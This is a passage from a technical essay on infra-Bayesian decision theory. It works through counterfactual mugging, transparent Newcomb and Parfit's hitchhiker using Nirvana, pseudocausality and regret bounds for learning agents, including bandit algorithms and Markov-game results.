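Nirvana does not appear in this theorem because Θ takes the whole policy as its input. Appel and Kosoy prove separately that one can translate such a hypothesis into a set of ordinary environments with Nirvana, without changing the value of any policy, if the problem is pseudocausal. A problem is pseudocausal if every false prediction has some chance of being exposed. Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal because the agent can expose a false prediction whenever the coin falls tails.

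### Keeping account of the other branch

The calculations so far compare policies before the toss, but an agent might change its mind after seeing tails. Updateless decision theory avoids this by never updating on the observation. An infra-Bayesian agent does update, but it keeps track of what its policy earns in the branches that did not occur.

After an observation, the agent describes each environment in its set by a pair (m, b). Here m gives the probabilities of the histories that are still possible, not rescaled to add up to 1, and b is the expected reward from the branches that the observation has ruled out. To value an action, the agent adds b to the expected reward under m.

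When the coin falls tails, m gives tails a weight of ½ in both environments. The value of b is ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 if Omega foresaw that the agent would pay, and zero if it foresaw that the agent would refuse.

| After tails | Omega foresaw paying | Omega foresaw refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | $5,000 − $50 = $4,950 | ∞ | $4,950 |
| Agent refuses | ∞ | $0 | $0 |

These values are the same as before the toss, so the agent still pays. If it had dropped b and rescaled the probabilities, the worst cases would have been −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing, so it would have refused even with Nirvana in place.

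Leaving m unscaled also preserves evidence. Suppose an observation has probability 0.5 in one environment and 0.01 in another. An agent that rescaled both probabilities to 1, and then went back to complete uncertainty between the environments, would ignore that the observation was 50 times more likely in the first.

Appel and Kosoy prove that this update is dynamically consistent. For any policy and any history h, if changing what the policy does after h looks better to the agent once it has updated on h, then the whole policy with that change also looked better at the start. The same holds for "worse" and "equally good". The agent therefore never has a reason, at the start, to want its later self to choose differently. The theorem applies only if the update uses the agent's actual utility function and its actual policy in the other branches, since b depends on both.

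The record of other branches matters even without a predictor. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, the agent sees a coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails" without knowing which of two worlds it is in. In the "copy" world, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the "reverse heads" world, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

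| Policy | Copy | Reverse heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best policy is always to say "tails". But if the coin shows heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, the two answers seem equally good, since each earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The infra-Bayesian agent remembers that its policy earns 0.5 from the tails branch in the copy world and only 0.25 in the reverse-heads world, so it worries more about the reverse-heads world and says "tails".

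A reader of this example asked why the agent should defer to its earlier self. If saying "heads" on heads earned 0.1 instead of 0 in the reverse-heads world, an agent that had seen heads could get 0.1 or 1 by saying "heads", and 0 or 1 by saying "tails". "Heads" then looks better to the agent at that point, though the theory still recommends "tails". Kosoy replied that one could equally ask a Bayesian why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule if priors are subjective. She wants consistency mainly because regret compares policies from the starting point, so an algorithm designed for low regret should keep to that standard. She accepts that an agent may have reason to trust its later self more, for example if it has done more computation since.

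This is a good reason for a learner that will face the coin many times and collect the rewards of both branches. It is less persuasive for someone who meets Omega once, sees tails, and cares only about the money they can still get. If that person is dynamically consistent, they will follow the plan they preferred before the toss, but the original philosophical dispute is about whether they should.

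### Is the answer put in by hand?

Some readers have seen Nirvana as a trick. One critic argued that the modeller gives infinite value to the cases in which Omega is wrong so that the worst-case rule will ignore them, and that it would be simpler to exclude those cases. In the critic's view, the modeller has assumed the result, and using infinite values makes it look like a discovery.

For an agent that knows the rules, the critic is right about the arithmetic. Crossing out the two cells in which Omega is wrong gives $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, as does the one-line calculation at the start. But Nirvana has a practical advantage. Crossing out a cell requires comparing the agent's whole policy with the prediction, and an ordinary environment receives only the agent's actions. With Nirvana, the comparison happens when the agent acts. Appel wants problems in this form because it is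 more restrictive, which gives a better chance of finding a practical learning algorithm.

Appel later found that Nirvana also follows from the way an infra-Bayesian agent updates. The derivation begins with a third-person hypothesis, which describes the world from outside and treats the agent's actions like any other events. For counterfactual mugging, this hypothesis contains two distributions, both of which give heads and tails equal probability. In the first, Omega pays $10,000 on heads and the agent pays on tails. In the second, Omega pays nothing on heads and the agent refuses to pay on tails.

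To decide, the agent needs a first-person hypothesis, which gives the consequences of each policy it might follow. The natural way to get one is to update the third-person hypothesis on "my policy is to pay" and, separately, on "my policy is to refuse". Each update rules out the histories that the policy could not produce, and the agent has to assign those histories a value, as it does in any infra-Bayesian update.

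Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1, and that one distribution gave the observed event a probability of 0.2 while another gave it 0.8. If the excluded histories, in which the event doesn't happen, count as 0, expected utility under the first distribution is at most 0.2. That distribution will then usually be the worst case and guide the agent's choice, even though it gave the event the lower probability. If the excluded histories count as 1, expected utility under the first distribution is at least 0.8, so the second will usually be the worst case. The distribution that gave the observed event the higher probability should have more influence on the agent, so the excluded histories should get the maximum value.

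In counterfactual mugging, the maximum payoff is $10,000. Updating on "my policy is to pay" leaves the value of the first distribution at $4,950. In the second, the tails history in which the agent refuses is now impossible and counts as $10,000, which makes the average $5,000. The worst case is therefore $4,950. Updating on "my policy is to refuse" gives $10,000 for the first distribution and $0 for the second, so the worst case is $0. Using Nirvana with a value of $10,000 gives the same results, but requires adding an imaginary outcome.

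The same rule helps with a problem that has no predictor. An agent can go left for a reward of 0.4 or right for 0.5, but a cosmic ray may flip its decision and damage it, leaving it with 0. If the agent is almost sure that it will go left, then going right is strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so an evidential agent keeps going left and never learns that right is better. Appel models the agent as completely uncertain about which way it intends to go, with a 0.001 chance that a ray flips either choice. Under the update, the worst case is 0.4006 for going left and 0.5005 for going right, so the agent goes right. This suggests that the rule does more than reproduce the answer to Newcomb-like problems.

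The agent's behaviour still depends on how the modeller describes the agent. If every distribution in the hypothesis makes an action unlikely, the update gives that action a high value, and the agent may take it just because it was unlikely. Appel points out that it would be bad for an agent to launch nuclear weapons because it had been confident it would not. The modeller can avoid this problem by including, for every policy, a distribution in which the agent is likely to follow that policy. In counterfactual mugging, this means including a world in which the agent pays and a world in which it refuses, each with the prize on heads that matches the agent's choice.

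Kosoy removes Nirvana in a different way, by letting probabilities add up to less than one. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* develops this approach with "contributions", which generalise probability distributions in this way. When the agent contradicts the prediction, the history has no continuation, and its probability disappears. The agent minimises its worst-case expected loss, to which the missing probability adds nothing.

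Suppose we measure losses in counterfactual mugging from the top prize of $10,000. Winning the prize is then a loss of 0, getting nothing is a loss of $10,000, and paying the $100 is a loss of $10,100. The expected losses are as follows.

| | Omega foresaw paying | Omega foresaw refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | $5,050 | $5,000 | $5,050 |
| Agent refuses | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

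Paying has the smaller worst-case loss, again by $4,950. This version has no imaginary outcome, but it still assumes that contradicting a prediction is as good as the best result, because a history that adds no loss is worth exactly as much as one that ends in the top prize.

Appel's derivation is the stronger reply. It derives the value of Nirvana from a rule for handling evidence that one could accept without knowing about Omega, so the value is not arbitrary. Part of the criticism still holds, because neither reply explains how the agent came to connect paying on tails with a prize on heads. The modeller supplied that connection when writing the hypothesis.

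Kosoy said on AXRP in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism solves counterfactual mugging and similar problems. Others had invented updateless decision theory for these problems but had not fully formalised it. The theorems support Kosoy's claim for an agent that starts with the right hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy call this kind of analysis "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes the agent already has that hypothesis. They also note that the update requires an agent to know everything it would do in branches that never occurred, which real agents do not know. They consider it much more interesting to ask whether an agent with a broad prior could learn the right hypothesis by facing the problem repeatedly.

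## Counterfactual mugging when the agent must learn the rules

Suppose the agent meets Omega repeatedly without being told the rules. Omega sometimes asks for $100 and sometimes hands over $10,000, and the agent must learn whether and how its own behaviour affects the prizes. It starts with a prior over many hypotheses. Under the correct one, the prize on heads depends on what Omega predicted the agent would do on tails. Under others, the prizes are random or depend on what the agent did in the previous round.

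An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst case within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses, weighted by its prior. One reader asked how probabilities over hypotheses could be justified if the truth lies outside all of them. Kosoy answered that the class probably still contains a true but incomplete description of the world. The weights also determine how much regret on each hypothesis matters. Complicated hypotheses take longer to learn and get less weight.

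Write V(π, Θ) for the lowest expected discounted reward that policy π can earn in the environments that hypothesis Θ allows. The regret of π on Θ is

R(π, Θ) = max over π* of V(π*, Θ) − V(π, Θ),

and a class is learnable, as before, if one family of policies brings this regret to zero on every member as γ approaches 1. In repeated counterfactual mugging, an agent that refuses in a fraction q of the rounds, weighted by discount, has regret of $4,950q under the correct hypothesis. To learn that hypothesis, it has to refuse in a vanishing share of rounds.

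### Optimal policies learn whatever is learnable

Appel and Kosoy's Proposition 12 extends the classical guarantee for Bayesian learners to infra-Bayesian hypotheses. If a countable class of hypotheses is learnable, then for any prior that gives every member nonzero weight, the policies optimal for that prior learn the class. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a short proof that works for both ordinary and infra-Bayesian agents.

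Let the hypotheses Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that regret never exceeds 1. The averaged regret of a policy π is the sum of wᵢR(π, Θᵢ) over all hypotheses.

1. Since the class is learnable, some family of policies has regret tending to zero on each hypothesis. Its averaged regret also tends to zero. For any small ε, finitely many hypotheses carry all but ε/2 of the weight, and for γ close enough to 1 the regret on each of these is below ε/2. The remaining hypotheses add at most ε/2.
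2. The optimal policy for the prior maximises the weighted sum of the values V(π, Θᵢ). The best achievable value on each hypothesis does not depend on π, so this policy also minimises averaged regret. Its averaged regret therefore tends to zero too.
3. No term in the sum is negative, so wᵢR(π, Θᵢ) is at most the averaged regret. The regret on hypothesis i is then at most the averaged regret divided by wᵢ, which tends to zero because wᵢ is fixed.

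If the correct hypothesis about Omega has a weight of one in a thousand and averaged regret is 0.00001, regret on that hypothesis is at most 0.01. If the weight is one in a billion, the bound is 10,000, which is useless when regret cannot exceed 1. The agent still learns in the limit, but the proposition does not bound how long this takes. It also concerns optimal policies, which are usually intractable to compute.

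### Traps

Traps can make the proposition's condition fail. The heaven-and-hell example showed this without a predictor, but Omega can set traps too. Suppose that under one hypothesis, an agent that pays the first time it is asked keeps playing, and an agent that refuses never meets Omega again. Under a second hypothesis, these outcomes are swapped. An agent that pays the first time with probability p loses about $4,950(1 − p) a round in the long run under the first hypothesis and $4,950p under the second. At least one of these losses is $2,475 or more, however close γ is to 1.

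An agent with a prior over the two hypotheses can only bet on the more likely one. According to *Performance guarantees*, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps. This limits both theories, since many real-world mistakes are irreversible, especially fatal ones. As a rule of thumb, a class of hypotheses is learnable if no short run of mistakes is too harmful under any of them. Repeated counterfactual mugging meets this condition if every round starts afresh.

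### Trial and error over policies

The ordinary learner failed at counterfactual mugging because it credited rewards to actions, and it takes no action in the rounds where it receives the prize. A learner can avoid this by crediting rewards to policies. Before each toss, it commits to "pay if asked" or "refuse if asked", then credits that policy with the round's total payoff, however the coin lands. The average for paying then approaches $4,950, while the average for refusing stays at $0.

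This turns the game into a multi-armed bandit, where the learner repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, or "arms", and sees what it pays. Each arm is a policy for one round. In the infra-Bayesian version, a hypothesis gives each arm a set of possible distributions, and the environment may use any of them in any round. Every class of such hypotheses is learnable. The learner plays the arm with the highest observed average, and tries the others at a rate that falls towards zero without ever reaching it. If a hypothesis guarantees an average of V from some arm, that arm's observed average cannot stay below V for long. The learner's preferred arm has an observed average at least as high, so the learner's average earnings cannot stay below V for long either, even if the environment changes its behaviour to mislead the learner.

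Together with Proposition 12, this implies that a single infra-Bayesian learner will come to earn at least about $4,950 a round as γ approaches 1, if it is optimal for a prior over such hypotheses and the prior gives the correct one some weight. The argument covers any repeated Newcomb-like game with finitely many policies per round, as long as the predictor responds only to the policy for the current round.

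The speed of such learning is well understood. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) reviews the standard bounds for rewards between −1 and 1. With n arms and N rounds, the best algorithms keep total regret to the order of √(nN), and for every algorithm there is an environment in which its regret is at least a tenth of √(nN). Regret grows more slowly when one arm is clearly best. The UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm gives each arm a bonus that shrinks the more often it plays that arm, and picks the arm whose average reward plus bonus is highest. For the two policies in counterfactual mugging, UCB's average regret is at most about $1,170 a round over a thousand rounds, and $2.31 a round over a million.

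UCB is designed for arms whose average reward stays the same. Exp3, another bandit algorithm, works even when rewards change arbitrarily from round to round. It draws an arm at random, with higher probabilities for arms that have given higher rewards. It then divides the reward by the probability of having drawn that arm, so that it doesn't underestimate arms it rarely draws. Its regret also grows roughly as √(nN).

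Exp3 randomises, so the outcome depends on what Omega foresees. If Omega foresees which policy the learner draws, each policy has a fixed average payoff and the learner comes to pay. Suppose instead that Omega knows only the probability p that the learner draws "pay", and offers the prize on heads with probability p.

| Probability of drawing "pay" (p) | Average when it draws "pay" (5,000p − 50) | Average when it draws "refuse" (5,000p) | Average overall (4,950p) |
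|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$50 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $2,450 | $2,500 | $2,475 |
| 1 | $4,950 | $5,000 | $4,950 |

Refusing earns $50 more in every row, so Exp3 drifts towards refusing, much as value-based learners drift towards two-boxing when the predictor reads their probabilities. The regret bound for Exp3 still holds but is no longer informative. It compares the learner with the best single arm given the prizes Omega actually offered, and refusing is the best arm once Omega has stopped offering prizes. The learner can therefore have almost no regret by this measure while earning $4,950 a round less than the updateless policy would.

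UCB avoids the problem because it does not randomise. Given its history, it pays with probability 0 or 1, so an Omega that knows this probability also knows UCB's policy. But a hostile environment can exploit a learner whose next move it can predict.

### Using regularities

A larger difficulty is the number of policies. If a round can put the agent in any of k situations, with two actions available in each, there are 2ᵏ policies, or 1,048,576 when k = 20. By the lower bound above, bringing average regret down to 0.01 in the hardest environments can take 100 rounds per policy, which is more than 100 million rounds for 20 situations.

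Kosoy accepts that an algorithm based on Exp3 would converge, but dismisses it as "blind trial and error of different policies". She thinks a good learner should exploit regularities in the world, including those in how predictors respond to the learner. If Omega follows the same rule in all 20 situations, a learner should be able to find the rule without testing a million policies.

Kosoy has a toy model of how this could work. Each hypothesis is a point in a d-dimensional space, and each outcome gives a linear equation that the true hypothesis must satisfy. In every round, the learner picks the unrefuted hypothesis with the highest guaranteed (worst-case) reward and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. If the reward is at least as high as guaranteed, the learner has lost nothing. If it is lower, the outcome contradicts the hypothesis, and the new equation removes at least one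 dimension from the space of remaining candidates. The reward can therefore fall short of the guarantee at most d times, however many policies there are.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy extends this idea to random outcomes. For hypotheses that constrain the distributions through linear equations, an algorithm modelled on UCB has regret that grows roughly as √N. The bound depends on the dimension of the hypothesis space and on two geometric quantities, one of which measures the angle at which a hypothesis cuts the space of all distributions, but not on the number of arms or outcomes.

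### A general bound

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy do the same for hypotheses of any form. Their algorithm has two parts. One part estimates what each action will lead to. The other picks a mixture of actions that would either earn well or help to tell the remaining hypotheses apart. For every hypothesis in the class, regret over T rounds is at most

2T × D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

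Here β bounds the total error of the estimates, α bounds how far they overstate rewards in total, and δ is the probability that either bound fails. D(ε), a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, is roughly the reward per round that the agent may still have to give up because some hypotheses lie within ε of its current estimate.

The bound needs α as well as β because an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose an arm always gives a reward of 0.8, and the agent has the true hypothesis that the reward is at least 0.7. An estimate of 0.9 is consistent with that hypothesis, but an agent that keeps relying on that estimate will receive 0.1 less than it estimated in every round.

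Appel and Kosoy control both errors with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overstates rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, so no bettor can keep profiting and neither kind of error can persist. For a finite class of N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ). With a million hypotheses and δ = 0.001, that is about 21, and doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 0.7. The bound on α grows as √T.

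How fast regret grows then depends on how fast D(ε) shrinks as ε does. If D(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows roughly as √T, and if it shrinks as √ε, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). Appel and Kosoy prove that if D(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, then regret grows as T raised to a power below 1. If D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

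### Episodes with several steps

The same paper gives an explicit bound for problems in which the agent moves through a series of states and the environment is partly free to choose the next one. Such a problem is equivalent to a Markov game, in which two players' moves jointly determine the next state and the reward.

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that sees the state and its own reward but never its opponent's moves. The paper shows that such a learner cannot feasibly match the best policy in hindsight. In the hardest case, an episode works like a combination lock with H binary digits. The learner gets a reward only if every digit is right, and the opponent scrambles the intermediate states so that they give no hints. Finding the combination is as hard as a bandit problem with 2ᴴ arms. Tian and colleagues therefore compare the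 learner with the value it could secure against any opponent, which is also the infra-Bayesian standard. Their algorithm runs fast and has regret of order K^(2/3) over K episodes.

Later work improved the rate. Appel and Kosoy's bound is of order H√(S³AK), where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduced a stricter standard, which counts only the policies the opponent actually used. Its algorithm has regret of order √K if the opponent never changes its policy and K^(2/3) in the worst case. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) achieves √K against every opponent under the same standard. Ignoring constants, this reduces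 worst-case regret over a million episodes from 10,000 to 1,000. The algorithm's time and memory requirements grow exponentially with the number of states, and whether a fast algorithm can match its regret is an open question.

These results assume different things about what the opponent can foresee. Liu and colleagues' opponent may know the learner's probabilities for the coming episode but not its random draws. Appel and Kosoy's opponent may respond to the action the learner actually draws, as an Omega that foresees actions does. Their opponent is more powerful, so they compare the learner with a lower value.

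### Hidden state

The learner sees the current state in all of these Markov games, so these games cannot represent counterfactual mugging step by step. What can happen after heads would depend only on the state the agent sees then, so no hypothesis could make the prize depend on what the agent would do after tails. Omega awards the prize based on a prediction of that choice, which it makes before the toss and the agent does not see. Adding the prediction to the visible state would change the problem, because the agent would then know the prediction before choosing.

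The right model is therefore partially observable, with the prediction as a hidden state. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* formalises repeated counterfactual mugging this way. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, part of that sequence, shows that hidden-state models with sets of possible transitions are equivalent to hypotheses made of sets of environments, so these models are general enough for the theory.

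Kosoy has proved that a class of hidden-state hypotheses is learnable if each has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever the environment does within the hypothesis. The second condition rules out traps, but the theorem gives no rate of learning. Repeated counterfactual mugging does not literally meet that condition when Omega's prediction is one of the states, because the agent cannot force Omega to make a particular prediction. The argument from trial and error over policies requires only that each round start afresh, so it does not depend on the condition.

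Appel and Kosoy's general bound can also avoid hidden states, because an "action" in their framework may be a policy for a whole episode, and an "observation" may be everything that happens in it. Repeated counterfactual mugging then fits the framework. But they work out D(ε) only for linear bandits and for problems with visible states, and if whole policies are treated as actions, the number of policies is again a problem unless the hypotheses have some structure to exploit.

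Before the bandit results came out, Kosoy wrote that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for infra-Bayesian problems with hidden states, though she thought it very likely that one exists. The bounds published since then, up to those of Liu and colleagues, do not cover such problems. Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent, but it handles only problems without states, and they leave multi-step decisions to future work. Hidden states are hard even for ordinary learners. Planning with them is PSPACE-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm for the general case. Regret can also grow exponentially with episode length unless the observations reveal enough about the hidden state.

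Kosoy has said that an infra-Bayesian agent "provably does converge to optimal reward" in repeated Newcomb-like games that are pseudocausal, a condition that counterfactual mugging satisfies. She adds that this agent is a standard for algorithms to meet, not an algorithm itself. Simple algorithms such as UCB already meet the standard in small repeated games, but no algorithm is yet known to meet it in problems with hidden states and many policies.

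### How much low regret guarantees

*Performance guarantees* concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. An example adapted from the essay illustrates both points. Each observation is a 0 or a 1, every 1 costs the agent $10 whatever it does, and one of its two actions wastes another $1. A sensible agent never takes the wasteful action, but a second agent takes it for as long as the 1s appear at exactly the square-free positions (those whose number is not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1), and never again after the first exception.

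In an environment that produces exactly this sequence, the agent wastes $1 a round forever, yet it can still have low regret on every hypothesis it holds. If a hypothesis leaves the observations open, the worst case is a 1 in every round, which costs the agent $10 a round. The square-free sequence has 1s in about 61% of rounds and costs the agent only $7.08 a round, including the wasted $1. The waste therefore does not affect the worst case. If a hypothesis makes the observations random, the sequence is so unlikely to last that the waste costs almost nothing.

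A partial description of the sequence is enough to remove the flaw. Suppose the agent also has the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is a 0, and that the others could be anything. A sensible agent then loses at most $6.67 a round, while the wasteful one can lose $7.08, so an agent with low regret on this hypothesis cannot have the flaw. The infra-Bayesian agent only needs a hypothesis that is close enough, whereas a classical Bayesian would need one that described the whole sequence. However, nobody has shown which classes of hypotheses would be close enough for the real world and small enough to use.

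The same weakness affects counterfactual mugging. Suppose the agent holds the correct hypothesis about Omega, which doesn't specify the agent's other income, and also receives $5,000 a round from a source that none of its hypotheses describes. If it always refuses to pay Omega, it earns $5,000 a round, which is more than the $4,950 that the hypothesis guarantees. It therefore has no regret on that hypothesis, although it could have earned $9,950 by paying. The convergence theorem guarantees only that the agent earns a minimum amount, so it no longer requires the agent to pay once other income lifts its earnings above that minimum.

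*Performance guarantees* illustrates this with a hot stove. An agent has learned that touching the stove always burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, and it values this unexplained luck more than an unburnt hand. Low regret no longer gives it any reason to avoid the stove. One could try to add hypotheses that everything apart from the stove makes the agent worse off by at most c on average, but it is unclear over what period to take the average. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will refute every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, the hypothesis depends on γ, and allowing hypotheses to depend on γ can make a class unlearnable. For example, the agent might consider it possible that the stove will burn it for half its expected lifetime and then turn things to gold. It could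 test this only by spending half its life being burnt.

Kosoy replied that an agent which touches the stove is exploring, as any learner must, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. The critic answered that the agent in the story had already finished exploring, and that a change in the weather should not undo what it had learned. Kosoy then conceded that a regret bound does not by itself keep the agent away from the stove. She argued that natural algorithms would still stay away, since an algorithm like UCB follows the best policy under some plausible hypothesis, and so would touch the stove only if doing so were part of such a policy.

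That is a reasonable defence of the algorithms, but the theorems are still as weak as the critic said. To rule out such behaviour, Kosoy also proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent should converge to a policy that stays optimal for the true hypothesis when a little noise is added. She then withdrew the proposal because two hypotheses can both be true, one more detailed than the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both.

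## Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor

In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees what is in both boxes before it chooses. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $100 if Omega, the predictor, predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full, and otherwise it is empty. Taking both boxes when box B is full would yield $101, but if Omega never errs, an agent disposed to do that always finds box B empty. The updateless agent takes only box B when it is full, and earns $100.

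A policy now has to specify an action for each of two situations, a full box B and an empty one, so there are four policies. As in counterfactual mugging, the hypothesis contains one environment for each policy Omega could have predicted, and the agent goes to Nirvana if it contradicts the prediction. The column headings give the policy Omega predicted, with the resulting state of box B in brackets.

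| Agent's policy | Always one-box (full) | One-box only if full (full) | One-box only if empty (empty) | Always two-box (empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $100 | $100 | $0 | ∞ | $0 |
| One-box only if full | $100 | $100 | ∞ | $1 | $1 |
| One-box only if empty | ∞ | ∞ | $0 | ∞ | $0 |
| Always two-box | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | $1 | $1 |

The policies "one-box only if full" and "always two-box" tie for the best worst-case payoff, so the maximin rule ranks them equally. However, "one-box only if full" earns $100 when Omega predicts it correctly, while "always two-box" earns $1.

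The $1 in the second row causes the problem. Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes whether box B is full or empty, so it leaves box B empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as Omega predicted. Omega was wrong only about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so it can't prove Omega wrong and never reaches Nirvana.

### A small chance of error

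Suppose instead that Omega makes a mistake with probability ε, filling box B when it meant to leave it empty or the reverse. The agent now has a positive probability of seeing a full box and of seeing an empty one, whatever Omega predicts. If Omega expects the agent to always two-box, but the agent would one-box on seeing a full box, the agent does so with probability ε. Its expected reward in that environment is (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × ∞ = ∞. Every cell in which the prediction differs from the agent's policy becomes infinite in the same way, so only the correct predictions determine the worst case.

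| Agent's policy | Worst case | If ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One-box only if full | 100 − 99ε | $99.01 |
| Always one-box | 100 − 100ε | $99.00 |
| Always two-box | 1 + 100ε | $2.00 |
| One-box only if empty | 101ε | $1.01 |

The agent one-boxes if box B is full and takes both boxes if it is empty, which is the updateless policy. This policy is best as long as ε is below 99/199, or about 49.7%. As ε approaches zero, the policy's worst case rises towards $100, but at exactly zero it drops to $1.

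### Which problems are pseudocausal

Appel and Kosoy define pseudocausality in terms of Θ(π), the set of distributions over histories that a hypothesis allows under policy π. If a distribution in Θ(π) gives positive probability only to histories that another policy π′ could also have produced, it must also belong to Θ(π′). When Nirvana is infinite, this means that what happens to the agent cannot depend on what it would do in situations that have probability zero.

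Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor violates the condition. If the agent's policy is to always two-box, the only possible history is that box B is empty and the agent takes both boxes. An agent that one-boxes only if box B is full would also take both boxes if it saw that box B was empty, so the condition requires the hypothesis to allow the same history for that policy. The rules of the problem don't allow it, because Omega would have filled the box for that agent.

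Hypotheses that need not meet this condition are called acausal. The translation into ordinary environments with Nirvana fails for them, but an agent can still reason with them directly. The "Maximin UDT" theorem covers acausal hypotheses, and an agent that compares whole policies in this way one-boxes on seeing the full box.

The standard problems divide as follows.

| Problem | When the agent can expose a harmful false prediction | Pseudocausal? |
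|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | Whenever it chooses | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | When the coin lands tails | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | When a letter arrives | Yes |
| Death in Damascus | Whenever it picks a city | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb, Omega sometimes errs | When an error shows it the other state of box B | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb, Omega never errs | Never | No |
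| Parfit's hitchhiker, driver never errs | Never | No |

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once he gets there. If she wrongly predicts that he won't pay, he dies and cannot show her that she was wrong.

As a rule of thumb, Appel and Kosoy say that perfect predictors cause no difficulty when the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it, but do when the agent has to make a good situation worse to make it possible. In XOR blackmail, refusing to pay leaves an agent who has received the letter worse off, but it prevents most of the letters. In transparent Newcomb, leaving the $1 means the agent gets slightly less when the box is full, but the box would not be full otherwise.

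A small change to transparent Newcomb turns it into a problem that Kosoy counts among those the theory can handle. Suppose Omega fills box B if the agent would one-box on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is then to one-box if box B is empty and take both boxes if it is full, which earns $101. If Omega wrongly expects an agent with this policy to take both boxes when box B is empty, it leaves box B empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and goes to Nirvana. The worst case is therefore $101, and the agent chooses correctly even though Omega is perfect. If Omega instead wrongly expects an agent to one-box on an empty box, the error is never exposed, because the agent never sees an empty box. But this error gives the agent a full box, so it never determines the worst case.

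### Rare and distant mistakes

So far Nirvana has been infinite, so any chance of reaching it has been enough. Later versions of the theory make it finite, partly because a hypothesis that offers a chance of infinite reward dominates all the others in the agent's prior, even if its weight is tiny. With a finite Nirvana, the chance of exposing a false prediction has to be large enough to make up for the harm that the prediction does.

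Appel illustrates this with a hitchhiker whose driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. Reaching town is worth 0.5 if the hitchhiker keeps the money and 0.4 if he pays, and dying is worth 0. A policy of paying is therefore worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If Nirvana is worth N, the values are:

| | Driver foresaw paying | Driver foresaw refusing | Worst case if N = 100 | Worst case if N = 1 |
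|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker pays | 0.396 | 0.01N | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Hitchhiker refuses | 0.99N | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With N = 100, the worst cases equal the true values of the two policies. With N = 1, paying still comes out ahead, but only by 0.01 to 0.005, because the rule no longer compares the policies' true values. Its estimate for paying comes from a world in which the driver misjudged the hitchhiker and nearly always left him to die. Appel warns that small changes to a problem like this can make the agent choose wrongly.

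The method comes even closer to failing in transparent Newcomb. Suppose Omega errs 1% of the time and Nirvana is worth $101, the most the agent can ordinarily win. If Omega expects "always two-box" and the agent's policy is to one-box on a full box, the agent earns 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2. "Always two-box" also has a worst case of $2, so the two policies tie again, although one-boxing on a full box is really worth $99.01. Nirvana would have to be worth at least $9,802 to raise that policy's worst case to its true value.

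Appel proved a general version of this trade-off for hypotheses made of ordinary probability distributions. Take any distribution that could arise when the environment expects policy π, and suppose the agent actually follows π′. Compare two quantities:

- the probability that the agent does something π would not have done, and so exposes the mistake
- how far the distribution is from those that a correct prediction of π′ allows, measured by the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event.

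If the first quantity is always at least x times the second, and ordinary utilities never exceed x times the value of Nirvana, then letting the environment mispredict the agent does not change the value of any policy. In transparent Newcomb with a 1% error rate, the smallest ratio is 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. The top prize is $101, so a Nirvana value of 99 times that, or $9,999, is enough, which agrees with the direct calculation. A problem can meet the condition if predictions about unlikely situations have little influence on what happens, or if Nirvana is valuable enough relative to other outcomes.

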